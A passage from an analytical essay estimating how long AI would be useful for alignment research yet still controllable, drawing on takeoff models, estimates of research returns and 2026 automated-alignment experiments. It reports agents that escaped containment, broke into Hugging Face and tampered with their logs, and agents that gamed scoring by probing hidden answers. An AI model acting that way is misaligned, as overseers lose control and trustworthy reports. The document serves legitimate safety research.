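| 20% | 85% | 3.25 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
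| 50% | 85% | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 60% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

All these windows are derivations; Davidson doesn't give any of them. The slower speed is about his average for a world in which AI doesn't help with research. In his post he expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold (2 OOMs). At 2 OOMs a year, the first row's window lasts a little over a year and a half, and the second row's lasts about ten months.

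The constant speed is unrealistic, since progress in Davidson's simulations gets much faster towards the end. The straight line may also be wrong. Davidson's post cites a sketch by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which a few tasks are easy for AI and most of the others cluster around a similar, higher difficulty. AI would then take over tasks slowly at first and very quickly once it reached the cluster. If the 50% and 85% marks both fall inside the cluster, the distance between them is less than 1.75 OOMs.

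The percentages in the table refer to the whole economy, because Davidson's 60% and 85% figures do. Someone who thinks AI becomes useful when it can do half of AI research should pick a starting figure lower than 50%, because AI will probably take over AI research sooner than other work. The rows that start at 20% are therefore probably closer to the truth for experimental alignment research. The end point is harder to choose, and moving it from 85% to 60% shortens the period of useful but controllable AI by between 15 months and two and a half years at the speeds in the table.

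### Why usefulness might come late

The worked example puts usefulness and danger on one scale, the percentage of tasks AI can do. This guarantees a window of useful but controllable AI if AI becomes useful at a lower percentage than it becomes dangerous. But an AI might be far better at some tasks than at others that people find no harder, so the percentage of tasks it can do doesn't determine which tasks it can do.

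Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, including plenty of training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that do limited harm. Much of the research that makes AI more capable has these features, but alignment research often lacks them. It is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, and a mistake about whether a powerful system is safe could be catastrophic.

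Carlsmith thinks the most important difference between capabilities and alignment research is how hard the results are to check. In some research, people only need to see whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what it means, but new data regularly correct them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to check results by thinking about them, and the record of progress is much weaker. Capabilities research has many numbers to raise and some ordinary science, while alignment research has a few such numbers, a lot of ordinary science, and an important conceptual part.

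*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example of a judgement that would be hard to check. Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI models behave, the risk is much higher than it looks, even though no single paper contains an obvious error. Physicists eventually dropped the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" because experiments contradicted it, but with a very capable AI, the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a misaligned system.

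A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter's reasons are that developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or even by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, and can try again after a failure, while alignment research has neither advantage.

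That conclusion seems too strong for alignment research as a whole. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging large programs and finding good training data. Carlsmith adds that flattery and cheating by automated researchers would slow capabilities work too, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them. He also expects automated experiments to help with conceptual alignment research, for example by testing ways to check arguments that people can't easily judge.

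Cotton-Barratt's order, in which AI takes over conceptual alignment research last, still seems most likely. How much later AI takes over that research affects the window more than the average level of automation does. If experimental research is enough to solve alignment, the window opens early, but if conceptual research is essential, most of the useful time could come near the end, when progress is fastest.

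### Why danger might come early

An AI that is very good at hacking or manipulation might be dangerous even if it isn't good at most human work. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. They think this might give society more time to respond. But it could also shorten the period when AI is useful for alignment and still controllable, if one of those narrow skills is enough to escape human control.

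Cyber skills already look like a candidate. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. Chan and colleagues also describe an incident in which about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is far from disempowering humanity, but the agents got around the kind of containment that is supposed to keep useful AI controllable.

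The window is negative if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. Suppose, on the scale of the worked example, that AI can disempower humanity at 60% but can't do the conceptual part of alignment research until 90%. The dangerous ability then arrives 1.5 OOMs before the useful one, which is 18 months at 1 OOM a year and three years at 0.5. These thresholds are invented for illustration, but they are compatible with Davidson's view that the danger point is somewhere above 60%.

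Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that AI would become too dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment. He expects any AI that could cause a loss of control to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because an AI that wants to keep its goals would eventually have to solve alignment itself to make sure that more powerful successors share them. So he thinks somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control.

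This argument works best for an AI that plans to build successors soon. An AI that took power mainly through hacking could put off the alignment problem, and in the meantime it might be no better at alignment than people are. Even if Carlsmith is right about what such an AI could do, people would still have to get it to do alignment work honestly. The argument makes a negative window less likely in terms of ability, but it gives little indication of how long a usable window would last.

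### What AI has already done

Experiments from 2026 give better evidence about the start of the window than any of these arguments do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes in full the experiment in which AI agents closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a well-taught strong model, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents were working on a small version of a central alignment problem, how people could supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

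A model with 0.5 billion parameters stood in for the human supervisor, and one with 4 billion stood in for the smarter AI. In the main test, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The larger model had to learn from the smaller model's answers, which were often wrong.

Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate computing environments and shared their findings on a forum. They could propose any method and run any experiment. They never received the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. They took five days to reach their final result, while the two researchers had spent seven on theirs. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, puts the cost at $22 per hour of agent work.

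The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the two researchers were tuning four existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Human direction also helped the agents, which progressed faster and ended with a higher score when each started from a different, loosely described idea. Without these starting ideas, they soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues later found no benefit from starting agents on ideas written by experienced researchers, possibly because they used a newer model and had the agents survey existing research first.

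Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new data. One worked for both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

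The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, they ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer, which was often correct. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also learned some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. They did this even though the task had a clear score that the researchers had tried hard to protect. Similar behaviour would be much harder to catch in conceptual research, which has no such score.

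Chen and colleagues found that agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing known alignment failures, but the researchers each submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, but none of the winning methods came from those attempts.

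In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a weaker model improved the alignment of a stronger one, which is closer to what the hand-over plan requires. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was training. The score also came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimizing for, and it covered only ten known failures.

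For alignment problems that people can measure, these experiments put the start of the window no later than 2026. They don't show that AI can do the conceptual part, or that it can find failures nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues also warn that the pace may not last. In their main experiments, each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer. Alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

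## Would AI progress keep accelerating once AI does all AI research?

Progress would keep accelerating after full automation of AI research if the returns to research effort, or r, were greater than 1. This is the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Acceleration driven only by better algorithms and data, with no growth in the stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

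Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that software alone would keep progress accelerating, if people do nothing to slow it down. This affects the length of the alignment window only if people can still control the first AI that automates all AI research, because otherwise the window has already ended.

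### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues apply the semi-endogenous growth model to software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves, and E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their ability.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software doubles, the same team's percentage growth rate halves if β is 1, but falls by about 16% if β is 0.25.

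After full automation, the simplest assumption is that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the percentage growth rate of software rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

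In the earlier example of 100 researchers, r is about 1.7 if each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, and about 0.6 if each takes three times as much.

Forethought gives human population as a historical case of r above 1. The population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. A larger population could farm more land and came up with better ways to farm it. Such acceleration eventually ends, because r falls below 1 as a system approaches its physical limits.

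### Evidence from human research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected this evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most of their figures come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
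| Computer vision (efficiency of training) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficient use of data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate the most relevant of Epoch AI's, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a much rougher estimate, calculated by dividing the median improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

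These figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. They also count only how software progress reduces the computing power AI needs, not the new abilities it brings. Eth and Davidson think including each of these could as much as double r, so their best guess becomes 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power, which AI researchers in a software intelligence explosion would lack.

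In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

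The intervals don't cover all of the uncertainty, because the measure of research effort is doubtful. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field. But the transformer uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Chan and colleagues point out that defining the field too narrowly misses some of the labour, while defining it too broadly includes labour that didn't contribute. Either mistake distorts the estimate of r if the misclassified labour grew at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, in which case including more of it would raise the estimate.

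The measure of progress is also crude. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field and had to assume that software had improved steadily. They think reasoning models may have broken that pattern.

### How Forethought reaches a median of 1.2

Davidson and Thomas Houlden define r as λα/β instead of λ/β in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They add the third exponent, α, because research in their model needs computing power for experiments as well as thinking. If the number of chips is fixed, better software increases only the thinking, so doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the total research input.

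Forethought's median assumptions are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Without the adjustment for computing power, the same exponents would give 2.4, so Forethought's 1.2 can't be compared directly with the 1.2 at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median by starting from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times:

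| Adjustment | r afterwards | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers |
| Greater ability | 2.8 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI |
| Later improvements | 4 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add to the gains from training |
| Fixed computing power for experiments | 3 | Past researchers could run more experiments each year |
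| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | Past researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale |
| Returns getting worse | 1.2 | Researchers will have used up more of the easy improvements by 2030 |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency into a number of AI workers. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the AI workforce would be as useful as that improvement. They settle on 2, because small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

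The cut from 3 to 1.7 is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed, which leaves out improvements that only work in larger systems. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply 3 by 9/16.

For the last adjustment, they assume that software can become about 10 OOMs more efficient before it reaches its effective limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as it approaches them. They subtract about 0.5 from r for the progress they expect by 2030. If full automation comes earlier, after less software progress, r should be higher when it arrives.

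The upward adjustments nearly triple r and the downward ones bring it back to roughly where it began, so small changes in either direction decide whether the median is above 1. With 1.7 instead of 2 for the value of greater ability, the chain ends at about 1.0. With 2.5, it ends at 1.5. (Both figures are derived by leaving the other adjustments unchanged and reducing r by the same 30% at the last step.)

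The cut for experiments is perhaps the easiest to dispute. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, although their model gives thinking and computing power equal weight. If the two had grown equally fast in the past, the equation would give a cut of one half, and the final r would be about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most informative experiments are nearly as big as the largest training runs. Companies couldn't run many more experiments that large as their computing power grew, because the training runs were growing too.

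Davidson and Houlden consider values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first. As a check, they also estimate r without converting better AI into an equivalent increase in the amount of AI. They cut 1.4 to about 1, because some gains in training efficiency don't reduce the compute needed to run AI, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of reducing that compute. So the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the awkward step of converting ability into quantity.

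### Counting computing power as a research input

Estimates based only on researchers can attribute progress to human ideas when extra chips made it possible. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upward. For example, the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not find many more improvements of that kind.

Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the weighted growth of the two inputs gives an r of about 0.96 (derived from their figures). But the estimate leaves out researchers at universities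 and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses.

Even that r applies only if both inputs keep growing. If only the number of AI researchers grows, and computing power has two-thirds of the weight, r is a third as large. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates then fall from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, well below the threshold.

Their cut doesn't include Forethought's allowances for greater ability and improvements after training. Adding those would raise r back to between 1.2 and 1.8, but Forethought's last two deductions would lower it again to between about 0.5 and 0.7. These ranges combine the adjustments from both sources. So the case for a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on AI researchers needing less computing power than OpenAI's past spending suggests. The evidence is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reaches different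 conclusions about whether labour can replace computing power, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also get a return near 1 when they count every input. They estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing power also roughly triple. The return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs. They warn that the data are weak. They cite one estimate that software improves tenfold a year, which would put the return at about 2 if inputs still tripled.

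If only AI labour grows, a return of 1 for all inputs together is not enough to keep progress accelerating, unless doubling software efficiency is worth more than doubling the number of AI workers. Multiplying two estimates that Cunningham and colleagues take from older studies implies that doubling training efficiency is worth between one and two doublings of the AI workforce. The top of that range matches Forethought's choice of 2. If thinking had half the weight in research, r would be between 0.5 and 1.

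Cunningham and colleagues also test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, before full automation. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain acceleration, and that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. At that rate, a tenfold gain in software efficiency would make research only about four times as productive, when it would need to make it ten times as productive (again derived from their estimates).

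The gap seems to be closing, because Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect of each point has recently been growing. In a note on the paper, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose but says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. According to METR, the most uncertain part is how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

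### How soon progress could become ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's higher estimates were right. They average the exponents from the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39. Each time software doubles, it grows 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

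For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one estimate of how fast software now improves the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the time passes before progress looks explosive. The first four doublings take a little over a year, and the last five take less than five months. At today's constant pace, all nine would take more than three years. (The split between early and late doublings is derived from the same formula.)

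The calculation starts at full automation and assumes that r stays the same, that neither data nor computing power limits research, and that AI research effort grows in proportion to software quality. The last assumption is exactly right if A measures how efficiently AI runs, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of copies. But the 4.5 months and the estimates of r measure training efficiency. More efficient training produces a better AI, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption of proportional growth potentially questionable, and add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In that case, better AI would add more to research than the calculation assumes.

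The estimate assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, even though millions of AIs would have replaced a few thousand human researchers. If progress were twice as fast from the start, the whole process would take half as long.

The value of λ is a reason to think the opposite. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the ratio only shows whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ.

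With the same r of 1.4 but Forethought's λ of 0.6, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 37 months instead of 17. This calculation keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and still leaves out limits on computing power. With all of Forethought's median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 long before progress is ten times as fast. Most of the extra speed in that case comes from the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research.

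### Where the equation breaks down

If r stayed above 1, the equation would give infinite progress in a finite time. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, that would happen less than 19 months after full automation. Real software has limits, so the equation must fail before then. The important question is how much progress happens first.

Economists developed this kind of model for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation sets no limit on how much research people or AIs can do at once. But even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

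Training time is another obstacle. The largest training runs can take three months or more, but the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation takes about two weeks. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Developers can also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, shortening the training runs to keep up would raise that to every six.

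AI might also speed up only some parts of software development. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that later end. For example, if the code that runs a model uses its chips at 50% efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can make it at most twice as fast. Once AI has made the easy parts very efficient, the parts it can't improve determine the overall pace. A few months of accelerating progress after full automation would therefore be weak evidence that r will stay above 1.

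### What r implies for the end of the window

The importance of r depends on how much AI can improve after full automation before it becomes too dangerous to control. Suppose the first doubling of software takes one month, as in an example by Eth and Davidson. The table shows how long it would take software to become 32 times as good (five doublings) or about 1,000 times as good (ten doublings):

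| r | Time to 32 times as good | Time to 1,000 times as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

These figures come from the equation with λ set to 1 and r held constant. They leave out computing power, training time and duplicated work. With a smaller λ, the rows would be closer together.

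If AI becomes uncontrollable after a 32-fold improvement, the alignment window closes within a year of full automation whether progress accelerates or not. An r below 1 gives people several more months, but progress is still fast. Eth and Davidson compare progress at r = 0.7 to roughly today's overall pace, including the growth in chips, except that AI could already do all AI research. If AI becomes uncontrollable only after a 1,000-fold improvement, the window lasts more than four years at an r of 0.7 and less than three months at an r of 3.

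Chips would probably not stay fixed for four years. Forethought gives AI-designed chips about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration by themselves, higher than its estimate for software, and puts their r at around 4. In its model, the r values of different feedback loops add together, so progress could accelerate even if software's r were below 1. An acceleration that needed new chips would start later, because manufacturers would have to produce them. A low r for software would therefore delay the end of the window, but might not prevent a later explosion.

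Useful AI could also stay controllable for longer than r implies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at tasks where good data are scarce or results are hard to check. If an AI had to be good at those tasks to take power, it might not be able to do so until later. But conceptual alignment research is also hard to check, so AI might not get much better at that either.

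## How many months would the window last after full automation?

Under Forethought's median assumptions, the alignment window would last about seven months after full automation of AI research, if people lose control after three more years' worth of AI progress. A year's worth of progress is how much AI improved per calendar year in the early 2020s, from chips and software combined. The seven-month figure is derived from a simulation by Davidson and Houlden, who asked how much progress would fit into a short time but did not estimate when people would lose control.

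The estimate only covers the time after full automation, so it adds to whatever part of the window came before.

### What the simulation does

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 copies, each as capable as the company's average researcher and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900.

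The definition roughly fits the number of chips a leading company might have. Suppose the company trains the AI with 10²⁸ FLOP over a few months and then runs it on the same chips. If the AI gets as much out of each operation as a human brain does, the chips can run about a million human-equivalents. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have about 1,000 human-equivalents per researcher, which is close to 30 × 30.

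From that point on, the number of chips stays fixed and software improves in a series of doublings. One doubling is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. The simulation calculates how long each doubling takes from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research effort, and p measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.23 (2^0.3) times as fast. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, until it reaches zero at the effective limits.

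They ran the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits (years of progress) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for r comes from the adjusted evidence on human research. Davidson and Houlden calculate p by multiplying 0.6, their allowance for duplicated work, by 0.5, the share of software progress they attribute to thinking rather than experiments. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

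### How big the initial speed-up would be

Most of the evidence for the initial speed-up is guesses by people who work on AI. In one set of interviews, five researchers expected AI of this kind to speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. If chips drive half of AI progress and don't speed up, software progress would have to become about 10 times as fast to produce that fivefold speed-up. When the same researchers considered separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave higher figures, which implied that software progress would become 28 times as fast.

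Davidson and Houlden take other estimates from *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast said they would work about 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. From this, *Takeoff Forecast* calculates that full automation would make software progress 21 times as fast. It also adds up specific gains, such as choosing experiments better, and estimates that progress would be 5 times as fast with an AI that matches the best human programmers and 417 times as fast with one that matches the best human researchers.

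The simulation's equation gives a speed-up of about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of research by only 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 5.5, because faster thinking causes no duplication.

Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, lower than nearly all of these estimates, because they expect weaker AI to have already made many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrives. That is sensible, but the size of the reduction is a judgement. With a speed-up of 15 and the other medians unchanged, the derived window would be about four months instead of seven.

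### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software is from its effective limits by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. If the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and then works as efficiently as a brain, its training is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They allow for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

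Human learning could be much more efficient. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Language models learn best from about 20 pieces of data per parameter (the rough equivalent of a connection), so by that standard the brain gets far too little data for its size. A smaller system with more data might match it using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation, although nobody knows whether brains follow the same rule.

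Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow nerve signals, might add a factor of 3 to 100, and a better learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. With a few smaller items, the total gain over human learning comes to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

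Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, Davidson and Houlden treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 OOMs, possibly more. But its estimate for gains over human learning comes from Davidson and Houlden, so it doesn't independently confirm that part.

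Critics of the paper think this range is much too narrow. One reader asked why better data should give a gain of at most 300 times, rather than 3,000 or 3 million, when no known physical law rules out the larger gains. Davidson accepted that the real uncertainty was wider than the simulated range and that very dramatic explosions deserved more probability. He still thought that knowledgeable people's guesses at each gain were somewhat informative.

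Past progress doesn't settle how much further AI could improve without more computation. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times more efficient in three years, and it found no clear examples of much larger gains. But this measures how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old ability. The simulation requires an estimate of how much more capable an AI they could train with the same computation, and there might be room for much larger gains there.

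In response to another reader, Davidson raised the top of the range for gains over human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This raised the chance of making ten years of progress in one year by about ten percentage points, but hardly changed the chance of making three years of progress in one year. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for how powerful AI would eventually become, but much less for the first few years' worth of progress after full automation.

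### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden report how often software alone squeezes several years of overall progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to advance six times as fast as it recently has, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. The median initial speed-up of 8 is enough for three years of progress if the pace holds, but not for ten. To reach ten, software progress has to start much faster than the median or keep accelerating for a long time, and its limits have to be far enough away.

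Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in the past and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also finds it quite plausible that AI would get much better very quickly after full automation, because the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

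If people lose control after three years of progress, these results imply that the window has at most a 57% chance of closing within a year of full automation, and at most a 41% chance of closing within four months. The true chances may be a little lower, because Davidson and Houlden count the fastest year or four months of each simulation, which may not begin at full automation.

### From the simulation to a window of seven months

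Calculating a single window requires converting years of progress into software doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, and they count each of those doublings as two doublings of software, so software has doubled four times a year. If chips contributed as much progress as software, a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. Three years of progress then equal 24 software doublings, and the 11 years to the effective limits equal 88.

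A note in the paper uses a rate of four doublings of effective compute a year to convert the distance to the limits between years and doublings. This agrees with the figure of 88, since each doubling of effective compute is worth two of software. If the rate were four doublings of software a year instead, the limits would be at most 64 doublings away, or eight years of progress. No simulation could then have reached ten years of progress, but 18% did.

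With the median inputs, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The second takes 3% less time. After 15 doublings, r has fallen below 1 and progress starts to slow. A doubling then takes a little under nine days. The 24th doubling ends about 7.3 months after full automation.

If every doubling took as long as the first, reaching the end point would take nine months. So acceleration shortens the median window by less than two months, and the window can be short even without a software intelligence explosion.

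The next table shows how the window changes when one input varies and the others stay at their medians. Each window is derived from the published equations and ends after three years of progress.

| Input changed | Lower value | Window | Higher value | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 29 months | 32 | 2 months |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.6 | 12 years | 2.4 | 3 months |
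| Distance to effective limits | 6 years | 9 months | 16 years | 7 months |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 8 months | 0.6 | 6 months |

The values for r are half and double the median, and the other values are the ends of the simulated ranges. Doubling r shortens the window by about four months, but halving it adds more than 11 years. When r is 0.4, the bottom of its simulated range, the equation gives more than 600 years. These long windows are not realistic forecasts, because companies would build more chips in the meantime.

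The distance to software's limits has little effect on the median window, which would still be about six months if software had no limits. The critics are probably right that the range is too narrow, but widening it would barely change this estimate.

### Is three years of progress the right end point?

Davidson and Houlden point out that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three to get to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Each step greatly changed what AI could do. After full automation, AI would already match human researchers, so another step of that size would probably make it clearly better than people at AI research.

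Some rough arithmetic makes this more concrete. Using estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden equate six years of progress with 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and also much more capable. Half of that, measured in orders of magnitude, would be about 30 times as many copies thinking twice as fast. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers would then have about a million, thinking 60 times as fast as people. The same estimates imply that each would be better than the best human researcher, by about two-thirds of the gap between the best human and the median one at a leading AI company. (These figures are derived by assuming that the gains come evenly over the six years.)

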